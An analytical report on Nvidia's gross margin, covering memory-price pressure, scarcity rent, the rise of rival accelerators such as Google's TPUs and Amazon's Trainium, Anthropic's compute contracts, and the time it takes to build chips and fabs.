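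A fourfold increase in Nvidia's memory prices would have lowered its margin by far more than three points. But Micron's figure covers all its memory, much of it ordinary chips for phones, PCs and servers, and makers usually agree on HBM prices about a year ahead. Nvidia's contracts probably delay the increase, which would fit Kress's warning that 2027 will be worse.

SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, went from an operating loss of 24% of revenue in 2023 to an operating profit of 49% in 2025. Samsung's gross margin is less useful here because it also covers phones, televisions and appliances.

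The only large DRAM makers are Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung, as they were in 2023, when Micron was selling memory for less than it cost to make. The number of competitors therefore can't explain why Micron's gross margin rose from −9% to 85%. A shortage can, which implies that the margin will fall when [new factories](#) open, even if no new company enters the market.

TSMC comes closest to being a sole supplier, yet its margin has stayed between 54% and 60%. It collects about $2,000 on a B200 that sells for at least $30,000, so it could charge Nvidia much more and the chip would still be profitable. Because it hasn't, Nvidia keeps more of the excess profit. Higher TSMC prices could lower Nvidia's margin, as memory prices have, even without a new accelerator on the market.

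AMD sells accelerators on the open market in competition with Nvidia, and Broadcom designs custom chips with Google and others. AMD's margin rose by only five points while accelerator sales boomed, and it remains about 25 points below Nvidia's. AMD's processors for PCs and game consoles lower its average, but its margin is also consistent with having to undercut Nvidia to win customers. A large, very profitable software business raises Broadcom's overall margin, and its managers have said that custom accelerators have lower margins than its other products. Neither company's accounts suggest that its AI chips earn margins like Nvidia's.

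### Why rivals make memory more expensive

AMD's accelerators and Google's and Amazon's custom chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the same three makers as Nvidia's chips, and are mostly made on the same TSMC production lines, so each new design adds to the competition for that supply.

In the earlier example, a finished custom chip is worth $28,000 to its buyer and costs $16,500 apart from memory, so the buyer could pay up to $11,500 for the memory without losing money. The merchant supplier could pay up to $33,500. If there is too little memory for both, the memory makers can raise their price from $3,500 towards $11,500 before the custom chip drops out, and the merchant supplier would have to pay the same. At $11,500, the merchant supplier's cost per chip would be $18,000, and its margin at an unchanged chip price would be 55%. Without the custom chip, it would be the only large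 buyer and could bargain for a much lower memory price.

Entry would then have moved profit elsewhere instead of eroding it, because customers would pay as much for accelerators as before. Higher memory prices also reduce rivals' margins more than Nvidia's. If memory makes up 35% of a chip's cost and its price doubles, a 50% margin falls to 32.5% and a 75% margin falls to 66%, assuming chip prices stay the same. The memory shortage could push out some firms that would otherwise compete with Nvidia after the shortage ends.

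### How much of the margin is scarcity rent

Fiscal 2023 is a rough guide to what Nvidia earns without a shortage, because it had too many chips that year. Its margin before inventory write-offs was about 65%. If it would earn the same margin today with ample supply, a chip that costs $10,000 to make would sell for $28,600 instead of $40,000, so scarcity would account for 29% of the price and ten points of the margin. This probably overstates the effect of scarcity, because Nvidia sold more gaming chips then, and these usually earn lower margins than accelerators.

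Rental prices are another test because they indicate what a chip is worth to companies that rent it out. Suppose a cloud company pays $40,000 for a chip and $15,000 for the equipment around it, rents it out 90% of the time for four years, spends 60 cents an hour to run it and wants a 10% return. It needs to charge about $2.80 an hour. Each 10-cent change in that price changes the chip's value to the company by about $2,500. If the company expected to get only $2.40 an hour, it would pay no more than $30,000 for the chip, and a supplier with a cost of $10,000 would have to accept a margin of 67%.

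Rental prices for AI chips have fallen sharply without reducing Nvidia's margin. In June 2025 Amazon cut the on-demand price of its servers with H100s, Hopper chips from 2022, by 44%. Nvidia's margin rose over the next two quarters, from 72.4% to 75.0%, because by then it was mostly selling Blackwell chips, which do more work for the same power. Lower rents on an old chip reduce Nvidia's margin only if they also reduce what buyers expect to earn from the new one. This suggests that much of the margin comes from Nvidia's lead in innovation.

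The use of older chips, however, suggests that Nvidia's margin depends on a shortage of computing. Kress said in August that Nvidia's chips were fully utilised in every cloud it supplies, and that Vera Rubin lowers the cost of a token, the unit of text that a model processes, to a thirty-fifth of what it was on the previous systems. If customers could get as many new chips as they wanted at that cost, few would pay to run the old ones, whose electricity alone might cost more than their output was worth. This is not yet a fair test, because Vera Rubin only began shipping in August and a figure like 35 normally describes a favourable workload. The resale price of Hopper and Blackwell chips will be a better test when Vera Rubin is plentiful. If old chips keep their value then, computing is still scarce. If they lose it while Nvidia's margin stays above 70%, the margin doesn't depend on the shortage.

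Kress expects supply to limit sales until at least the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. This evidence suggests that until then scarcity adds probably fewer than ten percentage points to Nvidia's margin, and that most of the rest would survive a return to normal supply unless a rival matched the performance of its chips.

### The SEC inquiry and the delayed report

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is investigating Nvidia's accounting practices. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, which relays American press reports from November 2026. The Wall Street Journal couldn't establish exactly what the SEC is examining, so there is no basis yet for linking the inquiry to Nvidia's gross margin.

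A separate problem directly affects the last reported quarter in the table, which ended on October 25. On December 4 Nvidia told the SEC that it couldn't file its full report for that quarter on time because of material weaknesses in its internal controls (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses*, 2026). A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Nvidia also said that investors should no longer rely on its earlier assessments of those controls, or on the opinion its auditor, PwC, gave about them. One reason it gave was that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone" (Dina, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, 2026). A board review is examining undisclosed ties involving senior executives.

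Auditors give one opinion on a company's accounts and a separate one on its controls, the checks it uses to catch errors. If they withdraw the opinion on controls, errors are more likely, but that doesn't show that any figure is wrong. The October quarter's revenue and margin come from NVIDIA's November 17 release and remain provisional until the full report appears.

Only a very large accounting error would change the conclusions about the margin. If Nvidia had left out $1 billion of costs in the October quarter, its true margin would be 73.9% instead of 74.8%. For the true margin to be 65%, it would have to have left out about $11 billion, more than a third of the costs it reported. Recording a sale in the wrong quarter would matter less, because the cost of the goods would be recorded in that quarter too.

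## Shipments and contracts: who has entered

Nvidia's managers blame memory prices for its falling margin, and the memory makers' profits support that explanation. But a company that sells everything it can make may be losing customers to other accelerators without its accounts showing it, so estimates of each designer's shipments are a better guide to how far rivals have progressed.

### Shares of computing power

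Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a database of the accelerators that each large designer has delivered since 2022. Because chips differ in computing power, Epoch converts them into H100 equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

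By this measure, Nvidia's share of all computing power delivered since the count began fell from 100% in early 2022 to 65% at the end of 2025. Google's share reached 18%, and Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers together held the remaining 17%.

Nvidia's 100% share in 2022 is an artefact of Epoch's data, which start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for everyone else because earlier information is scarce. Google was already making its fourth-generation TPU in 2022, but the database doesn't include those chips. Part of the later fall in Nvidia's share therefore comes from adding competitors to the data. The 65% share is more reliable, because the industry delivered about half of all the computing power in the database in 2025 alone, and the missing early chips would barely change the total.

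A cumulative share also changes slowly. Epoch estimates total deliveries at more than 10 million H100 equivalents in 2025 and about 20 million overall. If Nvidia's cumulative share had been 75% at the end of 2024, for example, a fall to 65% a year later would mean that Nvidia supplied about 55% of the computing power delivered in 2025. Nvidia's share of new deliveries is therefore probably below 65%.

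Designers rarely publish shipment numbers, so Epoch AI infers most of them. For Nvidia, it divides reported revenue from AI computing products by an estimated average price. Jensen Huang later said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, compared with 4.3 million and 2.5 million in Epoch's model. For Google, Epoch starts from Broadcom's revenue, estimates how much of it comes from TPUs, and divides that by a price based on component costs and Broadcom's likely margin.

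Epoch's estimate for Amazon was much further off. It first put deliveries of Trainium2, Amazon's main accelerator, at 2.5 million, mostly by working backwards from the size of two data centres. Amazon then disclosed that the number was about 1.4 million. Most of Epoch's ranges extend from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If Google's true total were 1.5 times Epoch's estimate, Google's share would be 25% and Nvidia's 60%. If it were two-thirds of the estimate, the shares would be 13% and 69%.

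Peak operations also overstate the performance of some chips, because a chip with slow memory or poor software may never reach its rated speed. Some chips that Epoch counts as delivered are not yet in a data centre with enough power to run them.

### Why revenue shares put Nvidia higher

Akimitsu puts Nvidia's share of accelerators at 86%, about 20 points above Epoch's figure, mainly because Nvidia charges much more for the same amount of computing. The table shows Epoch's price estimates divided by each chip's rating in H100s. A Blackwell B200 is rated at about 2.5.

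| Chip | Price per chip | Rating in H100s | Price per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | about $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 | $13,000–17,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | about $12,000 (paid to Broadcom) | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 (Amazon's cost) | 0.67 | $6,000 |

If Nvidia's 65% of computing power sold for $15,000 per H100 equivalent, Google's 18% for $5,200 and everyone else's 17% for $6,000, Nvidia would have 83% of the spending. At $25,000, the price of its older chips, it would have 89%. The two kinds of estimate are therefore consistent with each other. Nvidia's share would be higher still in a count of merchant chips alone, which leaves out the TPUs that Google uses itself.

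The prices aren't directly comparable, because Google pays $12,000 for a finished chip but also does much of the design work and all of the software itself, while Nvidia's price has to cover both. Even so, the price gap gives a rough idea of how far Nvidia's margin could fall if it had to win back Google's business. At $5,200 per H100 equivalent, a B200 would sell for about $13,000. It costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make, so the margin on the chip would drop from around 80% to 51%.

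### The entrants

The table lists the main designers outside China that compete with Nvidia or supply themselves. (Chinese chipmakers sell in a market that is mostly closed to Nvidia.)

| Designer | First accelerator | Large outside customer | Latest volume or revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (TPU) | 2015 | Anthropic | $12–13 billion paid to Broadcom in 2025 | Google's unknown, Broadcom's about 60% |
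| Amazon (Inferentia, Trainium) | 2018 | Anthropic | Over 1.4 million Trainium2 by February 2026 | Unknown |
| AMD (Instinct) | 2023, for its first rival to the H100 | Microsoft | Over $5 billion in 2024, $1.7–2.4 billion in Q3 2025 | 50% for the whole company in 2025 |
| Meta (MTIA) | 2023 | None | Hundreds of thousands of small chips by March 2026 | None, own use |
| Microsoft (Maia) | 2023 | None | Unknown | None, own use |
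| OpenAI, with Broadcom | Due by the end of 2026 | None | None yet | None, own use |
| Cerebras | 2019 | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |

Google has come furthest of the entrants. Epoch AI estimates that it paid Broadcom $7–7.5 billion for TPUs in 2024 and $12–13 billion in 2025. Most of the TPUs it bought in 2025 probably cost between $4,000 and $6,000 each, so that year's spending would have bought two to three million. At the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than any other company, a lead Epoch AI attributes to TPUs.

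Google delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). For years before that, outsiders could only rent TPUs through Google's cloud. Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent company Alphabet, said revenue from these deliveries was small so far and that she expected more in 2027. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said Google's first priority was to keep enough chips to develop its own AI models. Buyers who hope to use TPUs as leverage with Nvidia therefore depend on how many Google decides to supply.

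Alphabet doesn't publish a margin for TPUs. Google Cloud's operating margin rose from about 24% to 36% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, as operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion and revenue doubled to $30.7 billion. But most of what Google Cloud sells is not TPUs.

Epoch's central estimate of Broadcom's margin on TPUs is 60%, within a range of 50% to 65%. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall 75%. By 2025 Broadcom was telling investors that custom chips earned lower margins than the rest of its business, and in early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion that the margin was as low as 45–50%. At a 60% margin, Broadcom makes about $7,000 of gross profit on a TPU v7, while Nvidia makes at least $24,000 on a B200. Google's entry has moved some accelerator profit to Broadcom, but Google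 has kept much more by paying less for its chips.

Amazon's chip business depends heavily on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which Amazon owns a stake. Anthropic uses most of the Trainium2 chips. Epoch estimates that two data-centre sites Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about a million of them at the end of 2025, roughly 70% of the total. Amazon owns the company that designs the chips, and Amazon's outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less on Trainium than Broadcom does on TPUs. Trainium2's successor, Trainium3, became generally available in December 2025.

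AMD is the only large entrant whose accelerators were on sale to any buyer from the start, which makes it the best test of whether a cheaper merchant chip takes business from Nvidia. So far it has taken little. AMD's accelerator revenue was just over $5 billion in 2024, about a twentieth of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products in roughly the same year. Large buyers such as Microsoft paid around $10,000 for AMD's MI300X when Nvidia's H100 cost more than $20,000. Even at about half the price, AMD did not win over most customers, many of whom depend on CUDA. A mid-cycle upgrade of the MI300X sold poorly in 2025, but sales recovered with the MI350 series, which AMD priced at $22,000 or more.

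AMD's arrival coincided with lower prices for Nvidia's Hopper chips. Their average price fell 17%, from $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, by Epoch's central estimates, even though the later mix included the H200, which has more memory. Competition from AMD may have contributed, but the easing of the 2023 shortage and the launch of the newer Blackwell chips would each have lowered Hopper prices too.

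Meta and Microsoft make accelerators only for their own use. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, and in March 2026 it said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips. Most of these were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Meta also buys TPUs, so it still depends on outside suppliers. Microsoft has released little information about its Maia chip. Epoch believes that both companies produce far fewer chips than Google or Amazon.

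In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would develop 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators with Broadcom. The first are due by the end of 2026, so they have not yet affected Nvidia's sales.

The start-ups are much smaller. Cerebras makes chips that answer individual requests quickly and has signed a large contract with OpenAI, but as of early 2026 little was known about its revenue or shipments. Groq, which had a similar focus, told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, before Nvidia took over most of its business. Intel missed a 2024 sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi accelerators and wrote off $361 million of related inventory in 2025. Epoch thinks the designers missing from its data, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and the start-ups, together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

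Entry has therefore come mostly from Nvidia's own customers. Five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All except Oracle design their own accelerators.

### The TPU deals of autumn 2026

Three deals in late October 2026 suggest that the TPU is becoming a merchant chip. OpenAI's is the least certain. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, The Information reported that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs. OpenAI also advertised for an engineer to lead work on adapting its best models to them. The price and quantity are not public. OpenAI rented TPUs through Google's cloud in 2025, but after signing a new deal with Nvidia, it said it had no current plans to use them. Any TPU order would come on top of OpenAI's commitment to Nvidia, which Huang has put at about $600 billion through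 2030.

The deal with Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing power, is firmer. On October 27 Oracle (2026) announced that TPUs would be available through its cloud. Oracle plans to install the first TPUs in 2027 and add more over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026), but neither Oracle nor Google has disclosed the capacity or the price. No large cloud company other than Google had offered TPUs before. Oracle's customers, many of which compete with Google, will be able to rent TPUs without signing up with Google.

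Anthropic's commitments are the largest, and they are the best documented because it had to describe them when it filed to go public. The table lists the main ones from its October 26 filing, except for the Google figure, which comes from the amended version of November 2.

| Supplier | Amount | Chips | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | TPUs | Five-year leases | Unknown |
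| Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | TPUs and possibly others | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Google and other providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | TPUs | 2028–31 | Amount depends on delivery, price and deployment |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Mostly Trainium | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
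| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mostly Nvidia | To mid-2033 | After a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

Parekh put Anthropic's TPU-linked spending at roughly $400 billion. The three TPU rows total $408–433 billion with the amended Google figure, or $286–311 billion without the Google Cloud contract, which may also cover other chips. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the $125–150 billion is only Anthropic's estimate, and that the company left it out of its table of contractual obligations.

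If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, but from early 2027 it can leave its largest Nvidia-based contract, with SpaceXAI, on three months' notice. If TPUs and Trainium chips arrive on time, Anthropic could use them to replace the SpaceXAI capacity. Nvidia would keep the money for the chips it had already sold, so SpaceXAI would bear the first loss, and Nvidia would be affected only through fewer new orders.

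Anthropic says it manages Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips as "a single, fungible pool" (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If so, one of the biggest buyers in the market can already switch between suppliers, and CUDA protects Nvidia much less with Anthropic than with smaller customers.

The suppliers are also helping to pay for these purchases. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 and may provide up to $20 billion more, and Amazon bought $5 billion and may add up to $15 billion. Broadcom will accept as much as $42 billion of its rent as notes at 9% interest, which is added to the debt each quarter (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). A rent payment of $1 billion deferred for three years would grow to about $1.31 billion. At that rate the notes are not a hidden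 discount, but Broadcom could lose money if Anthropic can't pay. Orders from a company that the seller has financed are weaker evidence of demand than orders from an independent buyer. This also applies to Nvidia's orders from Anthropic and OpenAI, since Nvidia has invested in both.

### Contracts and deliveries

Most of the computing power in these contracts doesn't exist yet. Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not started by June 30, 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Its total commitments for computing and infrastructure are $895.4 billion in the amended filing (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). At the third-quarter 2026 rate of $9.9 billion, that total would take almost 23 years to spend. Spending will have to rise quickly, because $69.8 billion falls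 due in the 12 months after September. Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, so it can pay that amount even if its revenue stops growing.

Reporters' totals for the compute spending in Anthropic's October filing differ widely, which is a reason not to rely on any one headline. Forlini (2026) reported up to $567 billion, almost 30% less than the $800 billion in Downing (2026). The gap probably depends on how they treated contracts that Anthropic can cancel or may never use.

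AMD's largest orders are also mostly plans. In October 2025 Oracle said it would deploy 50,000 of AMD's MI450 chips starting in the third quarter of 2026, CIO Dive reported. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would bring AMD $1.5 billion, about as much as Nvidia earns in 28 hours.

A commitment to buy rival chips can affect Nvidia's prices before any of those chips arrive, because a buyer with a firm TPU contract for 2028 can credibly refuse a high price for Nvidia chips to be delivered that year. But it doesn't relieve the present shortage. The TPUs that Broadcom will supply to Anthropic under their April 2026 agreement, about 3.5 gigawatts, only start to arrive in 2027.

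### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

In March 2026, analysts at the bank Mizuho led by Vijay Rakesh forecast that Broadcom would earn $21 billion from Anthropic's AI orders in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. The forecast looks reasonable given Anthropic's later filing, which shows $161.2 billion of five-year leases. These average $32 billion a year, more than twice what Google paid Broadcom for all its TPUs in 2025, although the leases cover complete systems and the 2025 figure covers only chips.

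Forecasts for 2028 are bolder and harder to check. In July 2026, *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) reported one analyst's view that Google might overtake Nvidia in the number of chips. In October, Parekh relayed an unnamed analyst's estimate that TPU sales would reach $138 billion in 2028.

Both forecasts could be right and Nvidia would still be by far the larger business. Nvidia's own forecasts imply revenue of about $740 billion in the year to January 2028, so $138 billion would be less than a fifth of that. But if TPUs still cost a third as much as Nvidia's chips for the same computing power, $138 billion would buy as much computing power as about $410 billion of Nvidia's chips. Google could then supply a large share of the world's new computing power while earning only a modest share of the industry's revenue.

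Both forecasts depend on how much of the scarce packaging capacity and memory Google can secure. If Google gets more than Nvidia has planned for, Nvidia will sell less than it forecasts. If Google gets less, the TPU forecasts will be too high.

### How profit can grow while share and margin fall

In a fast-growing market, a leader can lose share and margin and still earn more. Nvidia's record profits therefore don't prove that it is keeping competitors out, though investors often treat them as proof. Suppose a leader has 80% of a market with sales of 100 and earns a 75% gross margin, for a gross profit of 60. If the market triples while the leader's share falls to 50% and its margin to 60%, its gross profit rises 50%, to 90 (300 × 0.5 × 0.6).

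| Case | Market sales | Leader's share | Gross margin | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 80% | 75% | 60 |
| Market triples | 300 | 50% | 60% | 90 |
| Market doubles | 200 | 50% | 60% | 60 |
| Market grows by half | 150 | 50% | 60% | 45 |
| Market stays at 300 while the leader weakens further | 300 | 40% | 50% | 60 |

In the second row, buyers would pay 37.5% less per chip if the leader's cost per chip hasn't changed, because a fall in margin from 75% to 60% takes the price from four times the cost to two and a half times. The leader earns half as much on each chip but sells three times as many. This is the erosion that the textbook predicts, even though the leader would report the highest profit in its history.

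Cisco's sales of core routers rose by 82% in 2000 while its market share fell by 15 points. Nvidia's gross profit grew from about $44 billion in fiscal 2024 to $153 billion in fiscal 2026, while Google and Amazon were delivering millions of their own chips. Nvidia's margin barely changed over those two years, so it has so far lost share of computing power without large price cuts.

If Nvidia met its revenue and margin forecasts for fiscal 2028, its gross profit would be around $537 billion. If its margin then fell to 60% the next year, revenue would have to grow by 21% to keep gross profit unchanged. With flat revenue, gross profit would fall by about $93 billion.

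## Design and construction records: how long new capacity takes

OpenAI began work on its own accelerator in 2024, and if its schedule holds, most of the output will arrive in late 2027. Nvidia's annual gross margin first rose above 70% in fiscal 2024, so even a customer that reacted at once has almost no chips of its own yet. The high margins of 2026 are weak evidence that competition has failed to erode them, because many of the competitors that high margins attracted haven't had time to deliver chips.

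### Three chip projects

Outsiders can date a few events in a chip project. Engineers start the design and later send the finished version to a foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry returns the first working chips, known as first silicon, and after testing the chip goes into data centres.

Google had discussed specialised chips since 2006 but saw no need for them until 2013, when it calculated that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google designed, verified, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months. The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit* dates the start to late 2013, which puts deployment in early 2015.

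A new entrant would struggle to develop a chip as quickly as Google developed its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The project's technical lead recalled in *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) that the first silicon needed no corrections, and Google Cloud says that applications were running on the chip in data centres within 22 days of the first tests. The chip ran trained models but did not train them. Google used an older 28-nanometre process and ordinary memory, and fitted the card into a hard-disk slot in servers it already owned. The design needed neither HBM nor advanced packaging, the two inputs that have limited accelerator output since 2024. Google also built the chip only for its own use. It first rented TPUs to outsiders in 2018 and first delivered them to customers' own data centres in 2026, more than 12 years after the project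 began.

Amazon took longer. It bought the chip start-up Annapurna Labs in 2015, and in late 2016 Annapurna assigned four engineers to explore a machine-learning chip, according to Day, King and Bass (2024), in *Amazon Plans to Rival Nvidia With Its Own AI Chips*. The resulting chip, Inferentia, reached Amazon's data centres by December 2019. Amazon announced Trainium, a chip for training models, in 2020, but customers could not generally rent it until October 2022. Amazon (2022) promised savings of up to 50% over comparable GPUs, but Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) judged the chip uncompetitive for the most advanced models. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Trainium2 became generally available in December 2024. It reached large volume in 2025. Trainium2 was Amazon's third-generation chip, and Naveen Rao, who runs AI work at the software company Databricks, told Day and colleagues that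 the third generation determines whether a chip line succeeds.

OpenAI (2026) reports that its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is a record for an advanced custom chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. The shorter count apparently leaves out about seven months of hiring and planning. Tom's Hardware says designing such a chip from scratch usually takes 1.5 to 2 years, and attributes part of the time saved to Broadcom, which reuses circuits across its customers' chips.

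Tape-out came less than halfway through the project. By late August 2026 OpenAI had been testing physical chips for only about three months, so the first samples took about six months to make. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had hoped to deploy the chip in the second quarter of 2026, then delayed it to the third quarter at the earliest. OpenAI now plans a first deployment by the end of the year. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow during 2027, with most of it coming near the end of that year. OpenAI and Broadcom aim to finish installing their planned 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-develop 10GW of custom AI chips*.

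| Project | Work began | First silicon | First use | Large volume | Start to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | Late 2013 | Early 2015 | Early 2015 | From 2015, own use only | 15 months |
| Amazon's AI chips | Late 2016 | Not public | December 2019 (Inferentia) | 2025 (Trainium2) | About 3 years |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Mid-2024 | About May 2026 | Planned for late 2026 | Planned for late 2027 | About 2.5 years |

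Delays like OpenAI's are normal. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of chip projects ran late and only 14% got a working chip from the first fabrication run. The figures are rough, because a vendor sponsored the survey and respondents reported their own results. Each correction adds months, because a wafer takes 12 to 20 weeks to fabricate, according to Wang. OpenAI already had a corrected version of Jalapeño in fabrication in August.

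Experienced designers launch new chips more often than these lead times suggest, because they work on several generations at once. Annapurna's co-founder put the lead time for an advanced AI chip at 18 to 36 months (Goldman, 2025, *Inside Amazon's stealthy chip lab*), yet Trainium3 followed Trainium2 after only a year. Google has gone from one TPU every two years to two in one year (Peddie, 2026, *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*). A newcomer has no earlier generations in progress, so it must wait the full lead time for its first chip.

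### Building a chip factory

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) has the broadest record of construction times, covering about 635 new chip factories, or fabs, built between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea (620), Taiwan (654), China (701), the Americas (736) and South-East Asia (781). In the 2010s, Taiwan averaged 642 days, while the United States averaged 918, up from 665 in the 1990s.

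Those averages may be too low for recent projects because VerWey counted only fabs that had started production by December 2020, which leaves out slow projects still under construction. They also mix leading-edge plants with less advanced ones and exclude expansions of existing fabs, which is how TSMC and Samsung add much of their capacity.

VerWey counts only from the start of construction, but in the United States a company must first pass the federal, state and local reviews described in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Semiconductor Digest reports a fab builder's estimate that going from permitting and design to the first wafers takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. The US estimate is about eight months longer than VerWey's 918 days, a plausible allowance for the steps before construction. The same builder gave 20 months for one very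 large plant in Taiwan and said construction costs about twice as much in the United States, although equipment costs about the same.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and started building it the next year. It originally promised full production in 2024 but postponed it to 2025 because of labour problems, according to Fortune (2024). The fab made its first engineering wafers, which test the process, in April 2024, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC stock rallies on upbeat Q3 earnings*. TSMC reported high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, within the year it first promised, with yields (the share of chips that work) comparable to those in Taiwan. High-volume production came about four and a half years after the announcement and six to eight months after the first test wafers.

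| Arizona fab | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | Engineering wafers in April 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Fab 2 | Building complete by April 2026, equipment from late 2026 | Planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | Equipment from September 2027 | 2028, if it keeps Fab 2's pace |
| Fab 4 | Site preparation by July 2026 | No date |
| Fab 5 | Ground broken on December 4, 2026 | No date |

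The equipment dates come from Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. Focus Taiwan reported in January that Fab 3 would receive its equipment in 2026, which now looks too early.

ABC15 reported in April 2026 that the Fab 2 building was complete, but TSMC plans volume production there for the second half of 2027, 15 to 20 months later. TSMC first aimed for 2026, then for 2027 or 2028. By January 2026 it had moved the date to earlier than 2028 because American customers wanted chips sooner.

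TSMC has not published a production date for Fab 5, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The fab would start production in mid-2029 if it takes as long as the average American fab of the 2010s, and in about mid-2030 if it takes as long as Fab 1 did.

Fab 1 reached good yields quickly because TSMC already ran the same process in Taiwan. A company still developing its process can take far longer. Intel's 10-nanometre process, for example, was about three years late.

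### Packaging and memory

TSMC has expanded advanced packaging faster than wafer or memory supply has grown, so memory has replaced packaging as the main bottleneck. TSMC set out to double its output of CoWoS, the type of packaging most accelerators use, in 2024 and again in 2025. Packaging lines print much coarser patterns than processor lines and don't need EUV machines, so TSMC can put them in existing buildings. In August 2024, for example, it bought a display-panel factory in southern Taiwan to convert.

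Packaging is still a demanding step. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that it affects the speed, power use and heat of the whole system as well as its yield. A new fab also doesn't automatically come with a packaging plant. TSMC was still applying for a permit for its first packaging plant in Arizona in January 2026, more than a year after Fab 1 there reached volume production. TSMC has now committed $265 billion to the United States, which includes packaging plants, according to James (2026) in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*.

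Memory capacity takes longer to add. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, expects new memory fabs to add meaningful capacity only in 2027–28, and cites a warning from SK Hynix's leadership that the shortage could last until 2030. The plans memory makers had announced by early 2026 fit the 2027–28 estimate, though high prices may have since led them to speed up.

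| Memory fab | Construction began | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, M15X in Cheongju | 2024 | Late 2025, with output growing in 2026 |
| SK Hynix, first fab in Yongin | Early 2025 | 2027 |
| Micron, first new fab in Idaho | 2022 | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Samsung, P5 in Pyeongtaek | Resumed in late 2025 | 2028 |
| Micron, second new fab in Idaho | 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Micron, New York | Early 2026 | 2030 |

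None of these plants makes only HBM. A memory maker also has to qualify its HBM with each customer before selling it. Samsung announced a 12-layer version of HBM3E, the generation before the current HBM4, in February 2024, but the chip reportedly passed Nvidia's tests only in September 2025. Samsung had made DRAM for four decades and already had the factories, so the 19-month gap was not due to construction.

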